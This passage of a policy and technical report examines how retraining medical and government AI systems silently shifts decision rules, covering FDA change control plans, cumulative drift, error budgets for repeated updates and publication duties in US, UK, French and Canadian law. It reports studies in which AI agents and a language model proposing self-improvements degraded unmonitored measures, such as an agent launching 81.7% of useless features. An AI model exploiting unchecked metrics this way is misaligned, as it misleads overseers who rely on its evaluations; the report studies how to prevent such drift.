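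*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 review of FDA records through April of that year, found similar gaps. It identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, so use is growing, though from a very low level. On an eight-point scale based on the FDA's recommendations, the plans' public documentation scored between 0 and 8, with a mean of 5. For nine devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the difference by hand.

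The review also found that the public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and no predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining. An outsider can learn from them that a manufacturer may retrain its model, but not what would prompt retraining or how the manufacturer would notice a faulty update.

The review counts 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, while Dabek and colleagues found 43. The two totals probably measure different things, since Section 515C also covers devices without AI and Dabek and colleagues counted only AI devices.

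Few manufacturers use plans, which Dabek and colleagues call a possible "missed opportunity", and they conclude that the barriers are still unidentified. They did not find that the process favored experienced companies, since manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans.

The rules may discourage some manufacturers from seeking advance approval for changes. A manufacturer has to predict its future changes and design the tests for them while it is still seeking approval for the first version, and it may never make those changes. If it finds a better training method or wants to add a new use, it will probably need a new submission anyway. If it departs from the plan, it may be unable to sell the device legally. A company that expects only one or two significant updates might reasonably prefer to file for each. These are inferences from the incentives, and a survey of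 manufacturers would be better evidence.

In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai sought a broader alternative, asking the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review. The FDA refused in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as varying performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also argued that holding one clearance does not prove a company's skill at developing such devices, and that it recommended PCCPs as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai's response, *Closing the AI innovation gap*, praises the FDA's efforts to adapt, including PCCPs, so the petition is not evidence that the company rejects them.

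### Rules outside the United States

In the European Union, medical AI can fall under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act exempts some changes from a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, and that the Act's term "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the device regulation. Under that regulation, manufacturers mainly manage changes through their quality systems and notified bodies, the organizations that assess devices before sale. A manufacturer may therefore need to analyze the same retraining in two ways.

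In 2023, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published joint principles on PCCPs. The principles call for clearly defined and verifiable changes, but they do not by themselves exempt a British or Canadian manufacturer from any review. Health Canada's 2025 guidance goes further and allows manufacturers of machine-learning devices to include a PCCP in a license application.

Japan has operated a system similar to the US one, called IDATEN, since 2020. The authorities confirm a manufacturer's plan for future changes, and the manufacturer can then notify them of each planned change instead of applying for another approval. The notification gives the authorities a record of each change when the manufacturer makes it, whereas in the United States the manufacturer of a 510(k) device may simply document the change in its own files.

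### Trade-offs that a plan does not measure

A plan controls only the changes and measures it names. In the intensive care example, the update lowered sensitivity from 90% to 89.5% and passed. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 patients became unstable because of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and that all 35 newly missed patients were among them.

| Unstable patients detected (invented data) | Original | Updated |
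|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 200 patients | 180 (90%) | 145 (72.5%) |
| Other causes, 1,800 patients | 1,620 (90%) | 1,645 (91.4%) |
| All 2,000 patients | 1,800 (90%) | 1,790 (89.5%) |

The update still meets the plan's criterion for overall sensitivity, yet the software has become much worse at detecting sepsis. A separate criterion for patients with sepsis would have prevented this. The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate, and a careful reviewer might insist on including patients with sepsis. But manufacturers have to choose the groups before seeing how the retrained model behaves, and no plan can include every group.

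More groups would not help if the plan lacks the right kind of measure. Another of the FDA's examples is software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The summary of its plan mentions raising sensitivity. A more sensitive version may also flag more correctly placed tubes. The FDA advises manufacturers to check that a gain in sensitivity does not cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. That check would limit the number of false flags.

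Neither figure measures the effect on other patients in the queue. When the software moves an image forward, the images it overtakes are read later, and some of those may show a collapsed lung. An update could meet both targets and still delay these more urgent cases. To detect this, the manufacturer would have to measure how long other urgent images take to be read and set a limit on the delay before retraining the model.

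## Stopping many small updates from adding up

In the intensive care example, the plan let a retrained model lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity compared with the original device, so the total loss would stay within 2 points however many updates followed. If the plan had instead compared each update with the previous version, every update could have lost almost 2 more points. After ten updates, software that once detected 90% of unstable patients might detect only about 70%, even though every update had passed its test.

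### Non-inferiority margins

The plan uses a non-inferiority test, which is also used in drug trials. An update passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than a set margin, meaning the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below that margin. A developer can't pass by running a test too small to find anything, because a small test gives a wide interval.

An update that causes a real loss can still pass the test. In the intensive care example, the test had 2,000 unstable patients and 3% of the decisions flipped, so an update that truly loses 1 point would pass about 73% of the time, and one that loses exactly 2 points would pass about 2.5% of the time. Ten successive updates are therefore more likely to lose 10 points in total than 20, but a 10-point loss would already double the number of missed emergencies.

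Comparing each version only with the one before it can also make a system seem to be improving when it is not. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests repeated updates to driving planners, the software that chooses a car's path. The last update to one planner raised its score by 0.179 over the previous version. But in the main set of tests, no update method measurably improved on the original planner.

### The bio-creep study

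Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for gradual decline through a series of non-inferiority tests. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether it could happen to AI devices. The paper simulates a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model, and an automatic policy for choosing which to release. A new version was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

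In one simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Every two consecutive proposals therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final version over 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

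| Approval policy | Declining proposals | Mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limit bad approvals per proven improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing new versions with the latest version lost about 7 points when the proposals were declining. Comparing them with the original prevented that loss but did poorly on the mixed proposals. The original was weak there, so a mediocre new version could beat it and replace a much better one. The last two policies did well in both simulations because they protect earlier gains as well as the starting point.

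Those two are also the only updating policies in the table with a guarantee. Feng and colleagues define a bad approval as an update that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. The first policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, which still allows about two in 150 rounds. The second limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so a manufacturer that delivers more improvements is allowed more bad approvals. This second policy suits devices for which an occasional drop in performance is tolerable.

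This protection also delays improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the first guaranteed policy, 77.1% when proposals were compared to the latest version, and 79.0% when the manufacturer released every proposal.

The guarantees also assume that the patients stay much the same. When the simulated versions took turns being the better one, the first guaranteed policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same criticism of this approach. Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can run indefinitely without blocking too many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling the updates in between.

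### Errors over many tests

Even with a good comparator, a test can pass an unacceptable update by chance. Suppose a developer proposes ten unacceptable updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is 92%. The risk is smaller for a developer whose updates are mostly good, but a regulator can't know in advance which developers those are.

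The remedy is to set an error budget for the whole series. For ten planned updates, testing each at 0.5% keeps the total risk to 5% or less. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the allowance has to shrink as they go on. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use a formula that, in its basic form, gives update number *r* this share of a total risk δ:

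allowance for update *r* = 6δ / (π²*r*²)

The allowances add up to δ even if the updates never stop. If δ is 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. Stricter tests need more cases, but the number grows slowly. To detect the same difference equally reliably, the test for the tenth update needs about three times as many cases as a single test at the 5% level, and the test for the hundredth needs fewer than five times as many.

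Sun and colleagues tried this on AI agents that analyze data. One agent decided whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug, and was supposed to approve a non-equivalent drug at most 5% of the time. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update to make the agent better at recognizing equivalent drugs. When the researchers released every update, the rate of wrong approvals reached 9.8%. When they tested updates on one fixed benchmark, they still released a version above 5% in 4 of 20 runs.

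Their own method tests each update on newly simulated studies, applies the shrinking budget and compares every version with the same reference analysis. It released no version above the limit. The final agents had 82% of the ability to recognize equivalent drugs that they would have had if updates had been selected perfectly. The guarantee covers only the situations that the researchers simulated, although the wrong-approval rate never exceeded 5.8% in other situations. The method also requires simulating realistic cases with known answers, which is feasible for a drug trial with a standard design but much harder for intensive care patients.

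### Reusing the same test cases

Most developers have to collect their test cases from real life, so they are tempted to reuse them. But if a developer keeps revising a system after testing it on the same cases, the system gradually comes to suit those particular cases.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, show how far small updates can add up even when the developer learns only whether each one passed. They started from the best possible model, so every change would make it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The simulated developer changed the weight of an irrelevant variable and, whenever an update passed, pushed further in the same direction.

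With an uncorrected test at the 10% level, the chance of approving at least one inferior update was 75%. The performance measure was AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

A correction has to allow for every path the developer might have taken. The next proposal may differ depending on whether the last one passed, so a series of 15 tests has 32,767 possible proposals. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, which blocks many good updates. Feng and colleagues found more efficient corrections. When an update passes, its share of the budget can go to later tests. A developer can also describe in advance how it expects to update the model, and the correction is then smaller if the real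 updates resemble the planned ones. In a simulation with mostly good updates, an average of two updates passed under the equal division and 5.5 under the best correction. The retraining protocol in a PCCP might supply the advance description.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that improve themselves. In its experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Every change accepted by the paper's method was a real improvement, while up to 20.7% of those accepted by the other methods tested were not. The final classifier was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The method reveals only which change won, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. It compares each change with the current version, which is safe here because a change must be better,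 not just almost as good, so a series of real improvements cannot lower performance on the measure tested.

Testing each update on fresh cases avoids the problem of reuse but requires more patients. Ten intensive care updates, each tested on 2,000 unstable patients, would require 20,000 in total. Dividing the original 2,000 into ten reserved groups of 200 would not work, because the intervals would be about three times as wide. An update that left sensitivity unchanged would then pass only about 37% of the time. A manufacturer with few patients may do better to update less often.

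### When the balance between errors moves

A diagnostic tool can miss sick patients or raise false alarms about healthy ones, and its effective decision rule sets the balance between these errors. Small updates can add up to a large shift in that balance without changing overall accuracy. For example, if half of the patients tested are sick and each update lowers sensitivity by one percentage point and raises specificity by one, accuracy stays the same while the tool misses one more of every hundred sick patients after each update.

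| Version | Accuracy | Missed cases per 1,000 sick | False alarms per 1,000 healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 100 | 200 |
| Update 1 | 85% | 110 | 190 |
| Update 2 | 85% | 120 | 180 |
| Update 3 | 85% | 130 | 170 |
| Update 10 | 85% | 200 | 100 |

The original version of the tool raised two false alarms for every case it missed, but after ten updates it misses two cases for every false alarm. A doctor who relied on the original's negative results would be wrong to rely on the current version's as much, even though no single update changed either error rate by more than a point.

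An acceptance criterion can stop small losses from adding up if it compares each update with the original on both sensitivity and specificity. For example, it could require the entire 95% interval for the loss since the original to be below 2 points for each measure separately. With the test size and flip rate used earlier, update 1 would probably pass, update 2 would pass about 2.5% of the time, and update 3 would almost never pass.

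If one of the measures is left out, the agent can perform badly on it without being caught. Sun and colleagues also tested an agent that decides whether a company should launch a new product feature. Under one policy, they released any update that made the agent better at recognizing useful features, without checking how often it launched useless ones. In the worst run, the agent launched 81.7% of the useless features.

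A non-inferiority test limits only losses, so a large gain in sensitivity would pass even though it also changes the balance. Where neither direction counts as better, the developer needs an equivalence bound, which limits change in both directions from the original version. In the home-care example, having a child nearby originally lowered the approval rate by 4 points, and the city could require that effect to stay between 1 and 7 points. The update that raised it to 18 would fail, and a series of updates that each added one point would reach the limit at the third.

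### Choosing and changing the baseline

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that the original rule may not be worth keeping. The lender's old model refused nearly everyone in one district, including 100 people who would have repaid. A strict limit on changes to approval rates by district would have kept that rule in place. A baseline can also go out of date, as when doctors adopt a new treatment that makes early detection more valuable and false alarms less important.

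The original version may perform badly, so a plan also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on any earlier version. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), a study of adapting medical imaging models to new hospitals, includes a prostate model with an AUC of 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. The best adjustment raised it to 0.508, which is better than the original but still too poor to use. Comparing candidates with the original still helped in this study. Across 52 decisions, it led to nine harmful replacements, compared with 13 when choosing the candidate with the highest score on a small set of cases.

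These are good reasons to change a baseline, but not to change it with every update. A developer that wants a new baseline can publish its version and date, the reason for the change, and how its decisions differ from the old baseline's on the same cases. Whoever is responsible for the policy can then accept or reject the change as a whole. The developer should also keep reporting the total change since the first version. Otherwise it could adopt ten baselines in a row, each 2 points worse than the last, and lose the same 20 points as before.

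US device law fixes the baseline in a similar way. Under section 515C(c), new devices must be compared with the version from before any planned changes, so losses from those updates can't lower the standard for the next product. For a device on the 510(k) route, the planned changes must also leave it substantially equivalent to its own predicate. An updated version can become a predicate only if the FDA later clears it, so the FDA decides whether the baseline moves. But section 515C doesn't limit how far a series of these clearances can move from the first device.

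## Laws that require operative rules to be published

A manufacturer with an approved change plan answers mainly to the FDA and to the hospitals that use its device. A patient whose emergency goes unnoticed after an update may never learn that the device was updated. Public law, by contrast, starts with the person affected. In many countries, a government body that decides on benefits, detention or university places must publish its operative rules, meaning those it actually applies, and sometimes it must consult the public before changing them. Legislators and judges developed these duties for written policies and staff manuals, so it is often unclear what the duties require when an agency retrains a model.

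### Why people need to see the rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who fails to make law in eight ways, including keeping his rules secret, changing them so often that nobody can plan around them, and publishing rules that his officials then ignore. Fuller accepted that most people never read the law, but he still thought it should be published, because a few people do read it and others follow their example. Publication also lets people criticize bad rules and check whether officials are obeying them.

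In the home-care example, the updated system gave much more weight to having an adult child nearby. An applicant who knew this could explain that her son works nights, or that they no longer speak. If the city doesn't publish the change, she will probably fill in the form as before and learn only that the city has refused her.

### Publication duties in the United States

Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives federal agencies three separate duties.

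| Section | What it covers | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| 552(a)(1) | Substantive rules, general policies and interpretations, and every amendment to them | Publish them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal |
| 552(a)(2) | Final decisions in cases, other policies the agency has adopted, and staff manuals that affect the public | Put them online and index them |
| 553 | New or amended rules with the force of law | Publish a proposal, consider comments and explain the final rule |

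Section 552 is the Freedom of Information Act. People mostly use it to request documents, but agencies must meet the two duties in the table without waiting for a request. If an agency fails to publish a rule in the Federal Register as required, it may not use the rule against anyone who had no "actual and timely notice" of it. An agency also may not rely on a staff manual against a member of the public unless it has indexed and released the manual or the person already knew its terms.

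According to the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (1998), a court can invalidate an agency's action because the agency failed to publish a rule, but not if the person cannot show that the failure harmed them or that they could have acted differently had the rule been published. The home-care applicant could not have moved her son away, so her best argument would be that she could have sent evidence that he provides no care.

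Another weakness is that published rules can lag behind the ones in use. The Department of Justice has advised agencies to keep their published rules as current as reasonably possible and to update them at least quarterly. Quarterly updates are frequent for a staff manual, but an agency using a hosted AI model could go through several versions of the model in a quarter.

Courts disagree about what a judge can order when an agency fails to post a manual. The Department of Justice's *Proactive Disclosures*, a guide to the case law up to March 2023, reports that two federal appeals courts allow judges to order an agency to post documents online. A third allows them to order disclosure only to the person who sued, which does little for others subject to the same rule.

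### Working law

An unpublished document can settle cases just as a published rule does. Lawyers call the documents an agency treats this way its "working law". In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears asked for memoranda in which the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel explained decisions about whether to file complaints of unfair labor practices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had to disclose memoranda explaining decisions not to file, because those decisions ended the case and so the reasons for them worked as law. Memoranda explaining decisions to file could stay confidential because they were part of preparing for a lawsuit.

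This doctrine best fits the written parts of an AI system. If a benefits agency uses a system prompt to instruct a language model to treat a nearby child as a source of care, the prompt serves the same purpose as a staff manual. A written approval threshold also serves that purpose.

The law is harder to apply to a rule that a model learned from data. In *Sears*, the Court also held that the law covers documents an agency has and doesn't require it to write explanations it otherwise wouldn't. If nobody has described the new penalty for having a child nearby, the agency has no description to release. An agency that never investigates its updates would therefore have less to disclose than one that tests them carefully. Requiring agencies to record what each update changed would remove this incentive to avoid testing.

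Trade secrets are a further obstacle, since the Act's exemptions apply to these duties as well as to requests. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, note that a contractor's code may be a trade secret and that some agencies exclude software from the records they release. Withholding source code is reasonable, since a competitor could copy it. The case is much weaker for withholding a statement that having a child nearby now lowers the approval rate by 18 points, because that statement describes government policy and a competitor could not rebuild the product from it.

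### Notice and comment

Besides publication, Section 553 requires the agency to hear objections before it adopts a rule. The agency publishes a proposal, usually allows a month or two for comments, considers them, and explains the final rule. A court can set the rule aside if the agency skipped these steps or ignored serious objections.

The procedure has large exemptions. Agencies can skip it for general statements of policy, interpretations of existing rules, and rules about their own organization and procedure. They can also skip it for good cause, such as an emergency. The section does not apply to matters relating to public benefits, grants, loans or contracts, although Congress has separately applied it to the Social Security Administration (SSA). The US health department voluntarily followed the procedure in these areas from 1971 until it ended that policy in March 2025.

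State agencies have their own versions of these laws, and software can bypass them on a large scale. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment. Under these rules, it ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Programmers embedded rules like these in benefits software more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose.

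### When a model update is a new rule

US courts look at a rule's practical effect as well as its label. The leading example involving a model is *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (D.C. Circuit, 1988). A Michigan steelmaker had asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take its furnace sludge off the list of hazardous wastes. The EPA refused because a computer model predicted that lead and cadmium from the sludge would contaminate groundwater. The agency had never properly opened the model to public comment, and it told the court that the model was only one of many tools.

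The court examined how the EPA had used the model in practice. Of about 100 final decisions, the agency could point to only four that rejected the model's predictions. In three of these, someone had entered faulty data. In the fourth, the EPA granted the request on condition that the company run each batch of waste through the same model. The agency had also refused to consider criticism of the model's assumptions. The court concluded that the model bound the agency and therefore required notice and comment. It added that the EPA could keep using the model without that procedure if the agency stayed open to challenges to the model in every case.

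This test suits AI systems because an agency can track how often and why its staff depart from a model's recommendation. If officials overrule the home-care system only when a file contains the wrong address, they are correcting its inputs, as the EPA did, and the model's rule still determines the outcome of every case.

*McLouth* concerned a model's first version. The closest official answer on updates is GAO's *B-220184.4* (1989), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office on the fourth major revision of an EPA vehicle emissions model. It applied the same test, under which the EPA needed notice and comment if it treated the revised model as binding, but not if the model remained open to challenge in individual cases. The EPA's public workshops on the revision might have counted toward the requirement, but only if the agency also gave reasoned responses to significant comments. The opinion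 does not bind courts or specify how small a revision must be to avoid the requirement.

The statute defines rulemaking to include amending a rule. If a model is a binding rule, changing it should therefore require the same procedure as adopting it. But this depends on whether the "rule" is the model or its published description.

A Social Security Administration (SSA) program shows how hard it is to tell when retraining a model amends a published rule. The agency uses a predictive model to find disability claims that are likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. Engstrom and Ho report that the SSA took the program through notice and comment but said little about the model, except that it would consider factors such as medical history, treatment and symptoms. Almost any retrained version would fit that description, so if the description is the rule, retraining almost never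 amends it, whereas if the rule is the model's weights, every retraining amends it, even one that changes no decisions.

A more practical standard would require public comment when an update materially changes decisions. An agency could set an equivalence bound in its original rule and seek comment again whenever an update changes decisions by more than that bound. Courts have not adopted such a standard, but agencies could apply it using the paired tests described earlier.

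Engstrom and Ho doubt that existing law can provide systematic control. Whether an algorithm binds officials depends on how much freedom they keep in practice, which can change without any formal decision. Courts have also been inconsistent. In a 2007 case, the EPA had promised not to take enforcement action against certain livestock farms while it developed a way to measure their emissions. This left the agency almost no discretion, yet the court that decided *McLouth* held that the promise was not a legislative rule. A model that keeps learning may also change substantially between the comment period and its first use.

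They propose that notice and comment should be more likely when officials have little real discretion, when a system shifts benefits or burdens between groups, and when it helps decide people's claims. They consider public comment especially valuable for thresholds, because a threshold sets the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and no technical test can determine which error is worse.

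### Delay to useful corrections

Engstrom and Ho also warn that notice and comment is slow and that requiring it for every tool would discourage agencies from improving them. Delay can harm the people the procedure is meant to protect. For example, if an update would stop a system from wrongly refusing care to amputees, the wrongful refusals would continue during several months of consultation.

This is a good argument against consulting on every update, but not against publishing what changed. An agency can post a notice on the day it releases a correction. In urgent cases, the good-cause exemption lets it act first, and it can still invite comments afterward. Consultation before release is easier to justify for an update that makes a contested choice, such as shifting care from the city to applicants' children, than for one that restores the published rule.

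### The disability-claims software

Software can also change a rule by limiting what officials can enter. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) gives the example of eCAT, the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool. Examiners must use it when they first decide a disability claim. Its fixed screens and required fields take them through a five-step test set by regulation, and it produces a document explaining the decision. Judges who later review the case rely on that document.

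With version 9.0, the SSA changed the software so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use one of its medical-vocational rules, number 204.00, to direct a decision. The regulation stayed the same. Talbert argues that blocking a line of reasoning this way is especially hard to challenge because nothing in the file shows a judge that the examiner might have reasoned differently.

Talbert proposes treating a system's design as a possible binding rule when three conditions hold:

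1. Officials must use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
2. Its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases.
3. That design shapes the official record that courts review.

Agencies would then disclose the main constraints, such as which answers lead to which screens, and assess whether a major change needs notice and comment. This is a proposal by a data scientist, not a test that courts apply.

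The example is weaker evidence than it first appears. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the SSA was preventing mistakes. If so, the update may have brought decisions closer to the regulation. Talbert gives no figures for how many decisions changed, and accepts that removing the "release" option from the US immigration detention tool is a stronger case because it eliminated an outcome.

The second condition also fits step-by-step software better than a trained model. An update that gives more weight to a nearby child makes the model refuse more people without removing a screen or forbidding an argument. Talbert would exclude threshold changes and other adjustments that neither limit reasoning nor materially affect outcomes, which implies that a large shift in outcomes should matter by itself. The test would cover AI updates more reliably if such a shift were an explicit alternative to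 the second condition.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas made a change similar to the invented home-care example in earlier sections. Nurses there used to assess how many hours of help each disabled Medicaid recipient needed. According to Calo and Citron, the state decided in 2016 to replace that judgment with an algorithm, partly to save money. Nearly half of recipients fared worse. The system cut one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how it worked.

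The state had published a notice before the switch, but it was about merging two care programs. In *Ledgerwood*, a state trial court ruled in 2018 that the agency had broken state law by failing to notify people of the new algorithm, and barred the agency from using it.

Engstrom and Ho see this outcome as a sign of how poorly equipped courts are to examine algorithms. The recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, had obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinize, and the court relied on the missing notice instead. Relying on notice has a limitation, because a state could announce a bad algorithm properly and then use it. But publication duties also let a judge compare a notice with what the agency did without understanding the code, and the people who lost care did not have to wait for an expert to explain every error.

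Courts have applied similar reasoning to changes in an existing formula. Engstrom and Ho cite a 2015 decision against Idaho, in which a federal appeals court found that the state had given inadequate notice after it changed a statistical calculation of care budgets. The decision is a closer precedent for silent updates than *Ledgerwood*, which involved replacing nurses with software rather than changing an existing calculation.

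### A secret detention policy in the United Kingdom

UK judges have developed a duty to publish operative rules from general principles of public law. The leading case is *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011). From April 2006 to September 2008, the Home Office detained nearly all foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences while it tried to deport them. Its published policy contained a presumption in favor of release. The department told caseworkers to conceal the real reason for detention and to give reasons that appeared to fit the published policy.

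The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the department had falsely imprisoned two of these men. Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, said that people have a right to know the current policy so that they can make relevant arguments about their own case. Officials must also follow the published policy rather than an unpublished one, unless they have a good reason not to. But the men received only nominal damages, because the Home Office would have detained them under the published policy anyway.

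In *Lumba*, the Home Office had deliberately adopted a secret policy. When a model learns a new rule, perhaps nobody has adopted a policy, so a public body could argue that *Lumba* does not apply. An applicant would have a good reply, because the public body also has a duty to follow its published policy. If the published criteria say officials will consider the care a family actually provides, but the model penalizes everyone with a child nearby, the public body has departed from its policy whether or not anyone intended it.

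*Lumba* also helps answer the objection that nobody can read a model's weights. Under Lord Dyson's standard, an authority must publish what a person needs to know to make informed and meaningful arguments before the decision. Publishing several billion weights would not meet that standard. A short statement of which facts count, in which direction and by roughly how much would be far more useful, and the authority can produce one by testing matched pairs. It should also publish which facts it tested and the smallest change it could have detected.

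Engstrom and Ho suggest another readable check, which they call prospective benchmarking. The agency reserves a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand and compares their decisions with the algorithm's. Repeating this after each update would show whether the model had moved away from human practice. Officials make mistakes too, so a difference would be a reason to investigate, not proof that the model was wrong.

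### French rules on algorithms

A 2016 French law requires public bodies, under certain conditions, to publish online the rules defining the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. A person can also ask how an algorithm contributed to a decision. The answer should include the data the algorithm used and how it weighted the relevant factors in that person's case. A retrained model with new weights would therefore require a new answer.

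In 2018, Parliament allowed public bodies to make more of these decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so that the administration would not know which rules it had applied and could not publish them. France's constitutional court ruled on the challenge in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). It upheld the law on these conditions:

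- The decision must state that it is based on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics.
- The person can appeal within the administration, which may not then rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The court also required the body responsible to understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled a person's case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. The Conseil constitutionnel's file for a 2023 decision still listed the ruling among its case law on algorithms.

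A public body may still retrain a model, as long as it checks and approves the new version. The ruling doesn't specify what checks are enough. A body that checked only the new version's accuracy before approving it would find it hard to explain the rule in detail. The ruling also creates a problem for a body that uses a commercial model through an alias, because if the provider can replace the model without notice, the body has not approved the change.

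France also has the strictest answer to the trade-secret objection. If a protected secret prevents an authority from disclosing how an algorithm works, the authority may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. A company that keeps its algorithm secret therefore cannot sell it to authorities for fully automated decisions.

These limits do not apply in the same way if an official makes the final decision. Because the home-care system uses health data, a French city could use it only to assist staff. If staff nearly always accepted its recommendations, the city would formally comply even though those recommendations determined the outcome in most cases. The American binding-effect test is meant to catch this situation.

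### University admissions in France

A second French case concerned algorithms that ranked applicants for university places. From 2011, a national system called APB automatically assigned places in courses that could not select their students. When such a course had more applicants than places, the system ranked them by region, order of preference and family situation, and broke ties at random. The court's commentary, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), describes widespread criticism of the system's secrecy and use of lotteries. In 2017, the data protection authority ordered the ministry to correct several breaches of the law, including the full automation of these decisions.

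The replacement, Parcoursup, began in 2018. Its national algorithm sends out offers, and the public can obtain the source code, but each university ranks its own applicants and may use its own software to do so. Parliament exempted these local tools from the usual disclosure rules to protect the secrecy of selection panels' discussions. Candidates could ask for the criteria and reasons behind the decision on their own application, but outsiders could not. A students' union challenged the exemption.

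The court upheld it in April 2020, on the condition that each institution publish a report after every admissions round giving the criteria it used and, where relevant, how far it used algorithms to examine applications. This compromise protects discussions about individual candidates while making the general rule public. Because the report comes out after the round, it helps researchers and next year's applicants, but this year's applicants cannot use it to adapt to a criterion that changed a month ago.

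The delay does make the rules harder to game. If applicants knew that software rewarded certain words in a personal statement, many would add them, and the words would stop being informative. How strong this objection is depends on what a rule rewards. Publishing that a course values good mathematics grades may encourage applicants to study mathematics, which is presumably what the university wants. Secrecy is easier to defend when an agency is choosing whom to investigate, because a tax evader who knows the exact trigger can stay just below it. Engstrom and Ho likewise favor more openness for benefit claims than for enforcement. Even in enforcement, an agency could show its tests to a court or an independent inspector without publishing the trigger.

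### What Canada requires when a system changes

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since amended, explicitly covers changes to systems. Before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels for things such as independent review and human involvement. The department publishes the results.

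The department must then review and update the assessment on a schedule, and also when the system's "functionality or scope" changes. If a Canadian department used the SSA's fast-approval model and began refusing claims with it as well, that would clearly count as such a change. It is less clear that retraining would. If the retrained model has the same purpose and uses the same kinds of data, every answer in the questionnaire could stay the same, so even a prompt update might not reveal that the decision rule had changed.

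The directive also requires departments to monitor outcomes and to explain decisions to the people affected, which makes an unnoticed shift less likely. But it does not require them to run old cases through both versions and publish the differences. Adding that requirement would close most of this gap. The directive is also a government policy, not a statute, so enforcement is largely up to the government's own management.

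### Who has to publish

Nearly all of these duties apply to public bodies. Title 5 covers US federal agencies, state laws cover state governments, and the directive covers Canadian federal departments. *Lumba* applies to UK public authorities, and the French rules apply mainly to the public administration. None of them requires a private lender that changes its credit model to publish its new approval rule. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, but they need not mention that the same applicant would have received a loan a month earlier. Some newer AI laws place transparency duties on developers.

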